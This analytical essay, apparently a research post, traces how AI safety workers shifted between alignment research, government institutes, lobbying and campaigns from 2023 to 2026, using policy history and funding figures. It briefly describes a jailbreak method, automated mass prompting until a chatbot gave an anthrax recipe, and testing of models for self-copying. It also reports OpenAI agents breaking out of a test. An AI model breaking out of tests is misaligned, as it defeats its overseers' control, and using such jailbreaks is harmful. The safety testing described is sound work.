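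A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. If one of them is missing, the subject usually drops off the agenda. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time, reputation and sometimes money on a proposal long before anyone in power wants it, then attach it to a problem when a window opens. They have to act quickly, because the window closes when the alarming event fades from memory, officials decide they have done enough, or a new government arrives.

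Muehlhauser's 2021 advice to build skills and a reputation and wait for "crunch time" fits Kingdon's model of policy windows. But the model has a weakness as an explanation of careers. Under it, any policy a government adopts must have had a window, so it is easy to find one afterwards. A fair test requires dating the window by budgets, laws and official statements, then checking whether the hiring came later.

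### The opening of 2023

ChatGPT made politicians recognise AI as a problem. It had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute's letter followed in March 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it hard for officials to dismiss as a fringe opinion. Two weeks earlier, Altman had asked a US Senate subcommittee for a government agency to license the most capable models. In July the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell.

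Proposals were scarcer, since AI governance specialists had agreed on very little when Rethink Priorities surveyed them the previous autumn. They could, however, offer testing. ARC Evals (later METR), a group within Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had already tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and operate independently. A government could do similar work without passing a law.

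The politics were also favourable. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted his country to lead on AI safety. President Biden could act without Congress, and on 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that required companies training very large models to report their safety tests to the government. Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park opened two days later. According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration on AI risk. Both governments announced safety institutes around the time of the summit.

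Altman's licensing proposal needed an act of Congress and was not adopted, nor was the six-month pause. The choice of testing over licensing affected who could get a job, because a licensing agency would have needed mostly lawyers and inspectors, while a testing institute needed people who could run and attack language models. Many people who had those skills and were worried enough about AI to accept a government salary already worked in AI safety.

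### From one researcher to two hundred staff

Britain is the clearest example of political attention creating jobs. Computer Weekly dates the government's AI taskforce to April 2023, when it received £100 million. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* profile, instead traces the institute to a meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The meeting was in May, so the money came first, though the three men may well have influenced how Sunak used it.

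The investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the UK government's AI taskforce in June 2023. He found one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had put his PhD on hold to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience, some of it at DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Christiano joined its advisory board, and David Krueger, who later founded the campaign group Evitable, helped to plan its research. Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, raised the figure to 150 years. Combined experience is a poor measure of team size, since 150 years could mean 15 veterans or 50 recent graduates, but later reports gave numbers of people.

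| | All staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | 1 |
| May 2024 | | over 30 |
| September 2025 (McAleese's estimate) | 75 | 50 |
| June 2026 | about 200 | over 100 |

The figures for May 2024 come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and those for June 2026 from its job advertisement *Director AISI*. The Star gives "roughly 100 employees" for May 2026, which probably covers only the technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the appointment of one of the institute's strategists, also says the institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years. McAleese therefore probably undercounted the institute in 2025. Using the official 2026 numbers in his count would raise the non-technical share of the field only from 45 to 47 percent, because the number of technical staff would also rise.

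The early vacancies were close to alignment research. In January 2024, Wired-Gov ran an advertisement for a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead", who would build a team to test whether models could copy or improve themselves without control. Hardly anyone could have done that job for a government two years earlier.

Much of the technical work still consists of testing. The Star's profile describes four specialists trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. They report such failures so that companies can fix them. Other staff measure how well models can attack computer networks. In spring 2026 they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly complete a 32-step attack that takes a skilled person about 20 hours. But the institute can't forbid a release, and companies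 don't tell it how they train their best models.

Staff at the AI Security Institute also do technical alignment research. The institute lists among its subjects how reliably AI systems behave as their developers intend and how to control systems that are somewhat misaligned. Through its Alignment Project, it has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams, an average of about £450,000 each. The political opening of 2023 therefore expanded technical alignment work as well as governance work.

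Some of the institute's hires had no earlier career to leave. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The Star reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000, and that many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. Pay can't have attracted them to the institute, but they could choose government jobs only because the government had created them.

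### Whether the hires left alignment

Geoffrey Irving is the best case for judging whether such people abandoned alignment, because he explained his decisions both when he joined the institute and when he left it. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He left DeepMind for the institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and started work in April 2024.

Irving gives two main reasons for his move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and that every existing method still had to pass important milestones before anyone could rely on it. He also thought he could achieve more near policy, where senior technical people were especially scarce, and nearly everyone he consulted agreed. Working at AI companies had also made him uneasy because safety work there also speeds up AI, though he thought the tradeoff was often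 worthwhile.

Irving was much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he was hopeful that many approaches to alignment would work if researchers had enough time. But he doubted that research was moving fast enough, which gave him a reason to help governments coordinate. He also needed an employer for that work, and the political opening of 2023 created one.

At the time, he believed he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. *Reflections on AISI*, written about two years after he started, calls this "a bad take". He had assumed that most useful safety research needed an AI company's models and computing power, but he found far more scope outside the companies than he expected. He now thinks that company safety teams explore a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He helped start a team at the institute to work on safety cases, structured arguments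 that a system is safe enough to use. At first he spent about 80 percent of his time on this narrow technical work. By the end he spent 20 percent on alignment and the rest advising most of the institute's research teams.

Irving then returned to California for family reasons and went back to alignment full time, even though he thought the opportunities in government had recently "expanded enormously". 80,000 Hours introduces him as co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution (formerly Sequent), an alignment nonprofit that former institute staff helped launch in June 2026. A survey comparing his employers in 2023 and 2025 would have counted him as having left alignment, and one comparing 2023 with late 2026 would have missed his time in government.

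The interviewer on that podcast, Tom Reed, took a different path. He tested models at the institute before their release, moved to the think tank GovAI, and then became a podcast host. One career can't show how common such moves are, but it suggests that a person's first government job may not determine which part of the field they end up in.

Christiano's move is closer to a change of occupation. At the Alignment Research Center he had worked on the theory of alignment. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. According to CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety* (2024), he was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for abilities relevant to national security. This was technical governance, though a headcount like McAleese's would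 still count him as technical.

SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him a "doomer" because he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50 percent. The other four appointees in this round of hiring, the US institute's most prominent, took posts in strategy, operations, advice and international engagement, and none was known for alignment research.

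Christiano stayed in government after the change of president. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board, where he oversees safety at the company whose alignment research he once led. He remains a senior technical adviser to the government, but will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any evaluation of models, the main task it gave him in 2024.

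### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The American institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. Later that month Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs would cripple the institute. Neither it nor NIST had a permanent head at the time. Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

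Britain also changed its language on 14 February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped subjects such as bias to concentrate on serious dangers. But a minister, in a statement to the UK Parliament, repeated Bengio's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The narrower remit was little loss to people worried about misaligned AI. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had kept growing and had tested more than 30 advanced models since its founding.

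The contrast between the British and American institutes is good evidence for the political explanation, at least for government jobs. Alignment was equally hard in both countries, so doubts about it can't explain why the British institute kept hiring while the American one lost its director and its staff seemed at risk of losing their jobs. By 2026 the American centre had a budget of about $10 million a year, and the British institute had £66 million, roughly nine times as much. But two institutes are a small sample, and the British one had a large budget from the beginning, which may have protected it when ministers lost interest in the word "safety".

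The reversal had less visible effects outside government. In his second count, eight months after Trump revoked the order, McAleese found the older non-technical organizations much larger than in 2022. He made no count in 2024, so some groups may have shrunk after the election without his noticing, though a collapse of AI governance work would have been hard to miss.

Some groups put more effort into state laws, but they had started before the federal government lost interest. State senator Scott Wiener introduced an AI safety bill in California in February 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was among the bill's sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. After Trump returned, the states became the main place in the US to seek binding rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws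 from a budget bill, so states could still pass them. That September, Newsom signed a narrower successor to Wiener's bill.

The turn to the public is harder to date, but it seems to have begun before safety advocates lost influence in Washington. PauseAI had been protesting since 2023, and MIRI announced its own turn in January 2024, citing the public's response to its warnings. PauseAI's largest protest up to then, MIRI's book and the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence all came between June and October 2025, and look like a response to that loss.

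The campaigns grew in 2025, when they should have weakened if people had joined mainly because the American government was willing to listen. The public remained worried, and Kingdon's politics stream includes the public mood, so a defender of the political explanation could count 2025 as an opening too. But an explanation that counts government interest as an opening in 2023 and public interest as one in 2025 could count almost any year. Doubt about alignment explains the campaigns' persistence more simply, at least among founders who thought safety work was behind schedule.

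### Washington borrows ideas and rejects people

In 2026 American officials became more interested in the dangers of AI and more hostile to many of the people who had studied them longest. In April, for example, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had researched alignment at OpenAI and then worked at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Slashdot (2026), quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that he started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration, and some senior figures had not known about the appointment.

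Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's milder account, that it decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing the formalities. The *Post* relied on anonymous sources, but its explanation is more likely because the department gave no reason for changing its mind within days. A quarrel over his former employer kept an alignment researcher who was willing to work for the government out of an office that needed his skills.

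The scientist Chris Fall took the post instead and resigned in July, the second director to leave within three months by MeriTalk's count. Mills reported that the head of NIST would run the centre until the department found a successor. In June, the White House had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report. Without settled leadership or public results, the centre is less attractive to researchers than it was when Christiano joined.

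Attention to AI risk rose sharply after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Altman and Amodei called for an international slowdown, which Trump quickly rejected. His officials also began attacking effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of the AI safety field's early members. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology dangerous.

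The attacks shifted the argument from whether AI is dangerous to who was warning about it. Forlini attributes them to fears that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would hurt the American stock market. Effective altruists are also convenient opponents for a Republican administration. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70 percent of respondents leaned left, and most were white, male and highly educated.

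The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. The incidents and resignations of the same months could explain that growth even if Hegseth had no effect on it. The attacks may have had more effect on hiring, because donors from the effective altruism movement paid for much of the field's training in policy, and applicants for federal jobs now have a reason to hide ties to the movement that once helped qualify them. Burns, however, lost his post months before the slogan appeared, and over Anthropic rather than effective altruism.

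The administration meanwhile adopted some of the field's proposals. On 29 September it issued an executive order on superintelligence and announced an agreement with AI companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them. According to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*, Trump then named leaders for what he called the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Michael was one of the four officials named.

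Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the force, at its first meeting, commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. AI governance groups had recommended both kinds of work for years. About a month after his colleagues campaigned against effective altruism, Michael was responsible for carrying out one of the policies its members favoured. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been coupled with a ready proposal, but the people who had prepared the proposal were unlikely to get the jobs.

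### State laws and a proposed ban

The states were more open. California's law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect a year later, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law of July 2026 as the first to require annual independent audits of large developers. The need for auditors should create work in technical governance, but the audits don't start until 2028, so anyone who moved into policy in 2026 because of the Illinois law would be early.

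In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more radical bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's list of forbidden "precursor" traits would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown makes it unlikely to do so soon. Still, the idea was reaching election campaigns. Hashim and Irwin quote Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, calling for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself.

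Pause advocates had spent three years trying to make such a demand respectable, and the bill gave them a proposal to lobby for. It was also closer to what pessimists about alignment think is needed than the tests and reporting rules of 2023 were. But the bill is weak evidence that politics drew researchers out of alignment, because most of the campaigns' leaders came from outside alignment research and the campaigns began long before the bill.

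### Britain's wider opening

In Britain, the political opening of 2026 led directly to more money and status for the existing AI Security Institute. By September the minister for AI was attending Cabinet. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a committee of MPs congratulated him on the new role and asked him about OpenAI's July incident. Later that month the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, to vice-chair. She also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung had led governance work at OpenAI before she joined the British government in October 2023, so she, like Brundage, moved within AI governance.

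In October the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, nearly twice its earlier annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute was already recruiting, and its August vacancies included *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

On 30 November Burnham called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On the same day the institute, which had employed one AI researcher in June 2023, published a letter to him from its two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

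The compact is much weaker than the halt that MIRI wants. It would need the consent of China and the United States, whose president had just rejected a slowdown. Burnham also wanted international principles to come before a British AI law. Even so, negotiating the compact will take diplomats and experts who can say which checks on a model would work, and there are still few such experts.

### How the dates match

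The dates of hiring follow the dates of political change closely in government and loosely elsewhere.

| Political change | Hiring and new organisations |
|---|---|
| November 2022 to May 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4, the public letters | PauseAI founded in May 2023, ControlAI the same year; a British research team by September |
| October and November 2023: the US executive order and the Bletchley summit | Irving recruited in December; MIRI's governance team founded in February 2024; Christiano appointed in April |
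| January 2025: Trump revokes the order | The US institute's director leaves in February; the British institute keeps growing; campaigns grow |
| July to November 2026: the OpenAI incident, Coxon's resignation, Burnham's speech | Irreplaceable founded in August; £120 million for the British institute in October |

Campaigns could start within weeks because a founder needed little more than a website and free time, but governments took longer. The British taskforce received funding five months after ChatGPT appeared, had a small team five months after that, and reached 30 technical staff only in May 2024. A month-by-month comparison of political attention and hiring would therefore understate much of the connection.

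Some moves came too early to be responses to political openings. Hendrycks cut back his technical research during 2022, and Larsen and his co-authors published their argument for buying time that November, before ChatGPT's release. Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, six months before the OpenAI incident. They may have anticipated an opening, as Hendrycks says he did.

Sequent does not fit the table either, but for a different reason. Its founders, some of whom had worked at the British institute, chose alignment research just as government interest in AI risk was growing again. The departure of the former institute staff suggests that political openings do not always pull researchers towards policy.

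The latest opening will take time to affect headcounts. The taskforce took 13 months to build a technical team of 30 with its first £100 million. If the British institute spends its new money at the same pace, many of the new hires will not start until late 2027.

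## Funding, fellowships and jobs

Governments created some of the new governance jobs, but private donors paid for most of the rest. If money drove the shift away from technical research, donors should have begun to favour governance and advocacy before people moved. The grant records partly fit this explanation up to 2024. Since then, grants for technical research have grown so fast that they should be drawing people towards it.

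### Technical grants fell, then soared

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the field's largest donor throughout this period. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorts the AI grants in Open Philanthropy's public database into policy and non-policy, mostly by grant title. The non-policy total, excluding grants for evaluations and benchmarks of model capabilities, fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

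That would be a drop of 83 percent, but the actual drop was probably smaller. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety grants in 2024 at $46 million. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that roughly $25 million of that year's technical spending went to benchmarks. That left about $21 million for all other technical work, nearly twice the projection. The $62 million for 2022 also includes training programmes, which the later figure probably leaves out.

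The foundation seems to have cut technical grants for practical reasons, not because it thought alignment was hopeless. Peter Favaloro, who worked on those grants, said that it had too few technical grantmakers and had trouble hiring more. When his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

In 2025 the foundation's technical grants more than tripled, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. Its staff had concluded that more capable models made safety experiments easier, and that the field now lacked money and people more than promising lines of research. They invited proposals, simplified approvals and spent far more than the $40 million they had first advertised.

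Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* contains a broader series that covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Fieldbuilding means training and recruiting people for the field, including some who go into policy.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, non-policy grants without evaluations | $62m | $43m | $11m (projected) | | |
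| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | | | $46m | $157m | |
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | | | $168m | $351m | over $1bn (expected) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all AI safety | $7m | $30m | $13m | | |
| Future of Life Institute, grants | | | $5m (estimate) | | |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be added. For example, McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that Open Philanthropy gave $64 million to AI safety in 2024, less than half of Open Philanthropy's own figure for its broader category. He used the public database, which Berger has warned is increasingly incomplete because it generally omits money from donors other than Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. But those other donors provided only about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year, so most of the gap probably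 comes from different definitions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $13 million in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for 2022, according to an earlier version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Recipients that year included Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which do technical research, as well as GovAI. The fund's totals show that Jaan Tallinn gave more after ChatGPT, but not whether he came to favour policy.

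In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of cryptocurrency. A reader of McAleese's overview valued the gift at $600 million and guessed that the institute could convert half of it into cash, enough to spend $30 million a year for ten years, but doubted that it would manage to spend that much. McAleese estimated its 2024 grants at only $5 million. Some of its grants fund doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who study existential safety, while its own staff run its open letters and political campaigns. A table of grants therefore omits much of what the institute spends on advocacy.

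Other donors tended to fund technical work. McAleese put total funding for 2024 at $111 million. About $23 million of that came from the US National Science Foundation, a one-off programme at OpenAI and a fund set up by AI companies, all of which paid for technical research.

### Policy research, lobbying and protest

Comparable yearly totals for governance and public advocacy do not seem to exist, so the best evidence is individual grants. The largest of these with a published amount went to think tanks. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records that in 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $11.5 million over two years for the institute, which studies AI standards, control of computing power and international agreements. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which combines policy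 research with promoting AI issues.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for work on policy, law, technical governance, international coordination and strategy. A think tank could propose such work much more easily than a protest organiser could.

The foundation's views also made it unlikely to fund advocacy for a pause. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say it is very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. They want to keep AI safety bipartisan, and they are sceptical of rules that would do little to reduce the worst risks. A pause in the United States alone would endanger democracies' lead, and a worldwide pause would require them to stop extending it.

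They do value public awareness and good journalism about AI, which donors can fund without endorsing a demand. Tani (2026) reported in October 2026, in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had pledged to spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on coverage in mainstream and independent outlets. That is about six times the annual budget that the Center for AI Policy, a lobby group, had been trying to survive on.

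American tax law widens the funding gap between research and advocacy. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which can do only limited lobbying. Gifts to nonprofits that can lobby freely are not deductible, and many foundations avoid making them. A donor who thinks research and lobbying are equally useful therefore has a financial reason to choose research.

By 2026 these barriers had weakened, at least for a well-known organisation. Moskovitz, who had funded much of the field's policy research, gave MIRI $10 million after it had spent three years calling for a halt.

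### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) shows how quickly governance jobs could disappear when donors lost interest. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023 to lobby Congress for strong AI safety laws. CAIP wanted independent audits of the most advanced models, backed by a government office that could block a release. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said it was not advocating a pause, though he thought the government should be able to impose one. Its position was therefore between those of the think tanks and the pause campaigns.

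The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and CAIP's Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to recruit an employee but only about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. By January 2025 he had a team of ten, which cost at least $1.6 million a year. Then CAIP's funding dropped by more than half. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in reserve, enough to last until the end of the month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and four other donors had all turned it down. It soon announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down.

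The donors gave Green-Lowe little specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. The doubts about politics fit the second explanation for the shift. Berger wrote that governments had less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. People at CAIP lost their jobs because their donors had become less hopeful about Congress, though the staff still wanted to lobby it.

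CAIP's own weaknesses may also have mattered. It had hired suitable people as fast as it could find them, and much of its founding team had left after the first professional staff arrived. It reported 406 meetings with congressional offices and said three offices had accepted its proposed changes to draft bills. None of those bills passed, but few bills of any kind passed in that Congress, so a donor could reasonably have judged the record good or bad.

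Open Philanthropy still funded governance work. Its grant that year to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, averaged $5.8 million annually, more than three times the whole budget of CAIP, the lobby group it had refused to fund. That one refusal isn't enough to tell whether Open Philanthropy objected to lobbying or only to CAIP.

In the discussion of Green-Lowe's appeal, one reader suspected that funders with investments in AI companies, or close ties to investors, avoid funding groups that might slow AI down. The reader wasn't confident that this had hurt CAIP, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded it despite being an early investor in Anthropic. Another reader, who worked in government relations, suggested that press coverage tying AI safety groups in Washington to their wealthy backers had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work.

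Green-Lowe described twelve people who worked for CAIP or had recently left it. Three were lobbyists with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. Only Joe Kwon, who had studied interpretability and social cognition at MIT and Berkeley, clearly had a background close to technical alignment. CAIP's growth and collapse therefore changed the number of governance workers without moving many people into or out of alignment research. Green-Lowe said that the people most committed to AI safety, typically philosophers and computer scientists, were among the least likely to know how to operate in Congress.

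### From a grant to a career

A grant usually changes somebody's career indirectly, by letting an organisation advertise a post or a fellowship. A fellow may then use the experience and contacts to find a permanent job. This can take years. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 MATS was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and its graduates made up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some AI companies and government institutes.

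Donors built similar routes into policy. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million to RAND, a large American research institute, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who put part of it into a technology policy training programme. Matheny had worked in the White House, so trainees could learn from someone who knew what officials needed. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon fellowship, which places people with expertise in AI and other technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

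Some grants reach people before they have a fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* describes funding for people who wanted to study or explore AI policy, some of whom were still waiting to hear from graduate schools. Such a scholarship may not add anyone to the AI policy workforce for two or three years, and the political opportunity that attracted the student could have passed by then.

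McAleese found that the median AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy was about $257,000, enough to pay a small team for a time. The median from the Long-Term Future Fund was about $25,000, which might let one person retrain for a few months. Someone who lost faith in alignment and wanted to try policy research could apply to the fund for a small grant without first finding an employer. The fund also supported people entering technical research this way.

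Funders have supported training in both technical AI safety and governance. Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million to ARENA, the machine learning course. Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records $2.3 million for two fellowship programmes on AI risk and a conference on technical governance. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that its public fund helped train people for government. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 to all kinds of work on catastrophic risks. Most of the training money helped people enter one side of the field or the other, and only a few programmes, such as the Longitude course in Washington, set out to move technical people into policy.

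CAIP spent about $160,000 a year per employee. At that rate, a governance grant in Coefficient Giving's usual range would pay for between one and twelve people for a year, and the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would pay for about 36. These figures are only illustrative, because salaries in Washington are higher than in most places and some organisations also pay outside researchers.

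### Which jobs were easier to get

Technical training is hard to get into. MATS admits 4 to 7 percent of its applicants, so a cohort of 100 implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applications. Well over a thousand of those applicants are rejected, and some may choose governance without having changed their minds about alignment. Few policy fellowships publish comparable admission rates, so it's unclear whether they are easier to get into.

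For people further into their careers, the two paths had different barriers. CAIP needed lobbyists who already knew congressional staff, and a background in interpretability is little help with that. It paid well below the market rate, and when it offered even less in 2024, the candidates it attracted had what Green-Lowe called "serious and obvious problems". A technical researcher moving into lobbying would have had to take a pay cut and compete with people who had spent ten years in Congress.

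Pay generally drew people towards technical work. Coefficient Giving has said some people it tries to hire as grantmakers could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. It does not try to match those offers. If salaries alone had decided where people went, anyone able to do alignment research at a frontier company would have stayed there. Money more plausibly explains where people went if they could not get such a job or did not want one.

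Technical governance was the easiest part of policy for alignment researchers to enter because it used skills they already had. *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* notes that many people in AI safety had become excited about it within about a year. It calls for more technical analysis of questions such as how a government would enforce limits on computing power, or let auditors inspect a model without exposing it to theft. Some researchers may have found the work interesting, and funding was available.

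In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours already listed both technical alignment research and AI governance among its top recommendations. Its advice alone therefore doesn't explain why governance grew so much faster after the release.

### Whether the money came first

Donors funded AI governance work long before there was much demand for it. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes work it supported before the political opening of 2023. Berger and Oehlsen recall that the foundation did not know whether tighter regulation would reduce or increase the danger. It therefore funded academics, institutions that could study possible policies, and training for people who might later be useful.

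These organisations could expand as soon as politicians became interested in 2023. Earlier grants help explain why the field responded so quickly, but not why it grew when it did, since donors had been making such grants for years.

Later funding tended to respond to events. Open Philanthropy launched its first open call for AI governance proposals in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when politicians were already losing interest. It had made governance grants without an open call for years, so it reacted faster than the date suggests. Still, a foundation trying to create a political opening would be unlikely to have waited that long.

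The growth in governance would not have required an extraordinary amount of money. McAleese's two headcounts differ by 400 non-technical workers, about 85 of whom worked at new government offices. At CAIP's cost per person, employing the other 315 would cost about $50 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, because his first count left out some existing organisations, but it equals nearly half of all the AI safety funding he found for 2024. Donors must have made much of this growth possible, even if most did not start it.

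Growth in technical research is harder to explain by grants. Open Philanthropy's technical grants other than evaluations fell sharply between 2022 and 2024, but the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. Companies, governments and other foundations evidently hired or funded enough people to make up for the drop, and researchers on multi-year grants did not lose their salaries immediately. Without the drop, technical research might have grown faster and the shift to governance might have been smaller. This is the best argument that funding explains the shift, and it does not require donors to have preferred policy work.

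The pause campaigns mostly started without grants. PauseAI relied on volunteers, and MIRI relied on its savings. Grant money might have made the campaigns larger from the start, but it doesn't explain why people founded them.

The recovery in technical grants also does not fit the explanation that despair about alignment drove the shift. Coefficient Giving expanded these grants in 2025 because its staff thought alignment research had become more productive, while MIRI was telling the public that such research would fail. The grantmakers may be wrong, but they had access to proposals from across the field and were deciding how to spend money. If despair had driven the shift, people would have been moving away from technical work while the field's largest donor was increasing its funding for it.

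### Election money

By mid-October 2026, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that cycle's American elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). They supported candidates from both parties who favoured regulation. The total is slightly more than Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety research in all of 2024.

Much of this giving was a reaction to the AI industry. In 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, which opposed much AI regulation and began with more than $100 million in backing. It is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving after he saw the group's early fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024,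 when cryptocurrency companies used donations to influence candidates. He wanted politicians to feel able to talk about AI risk, and gave to people in both parties who seemed open to it.

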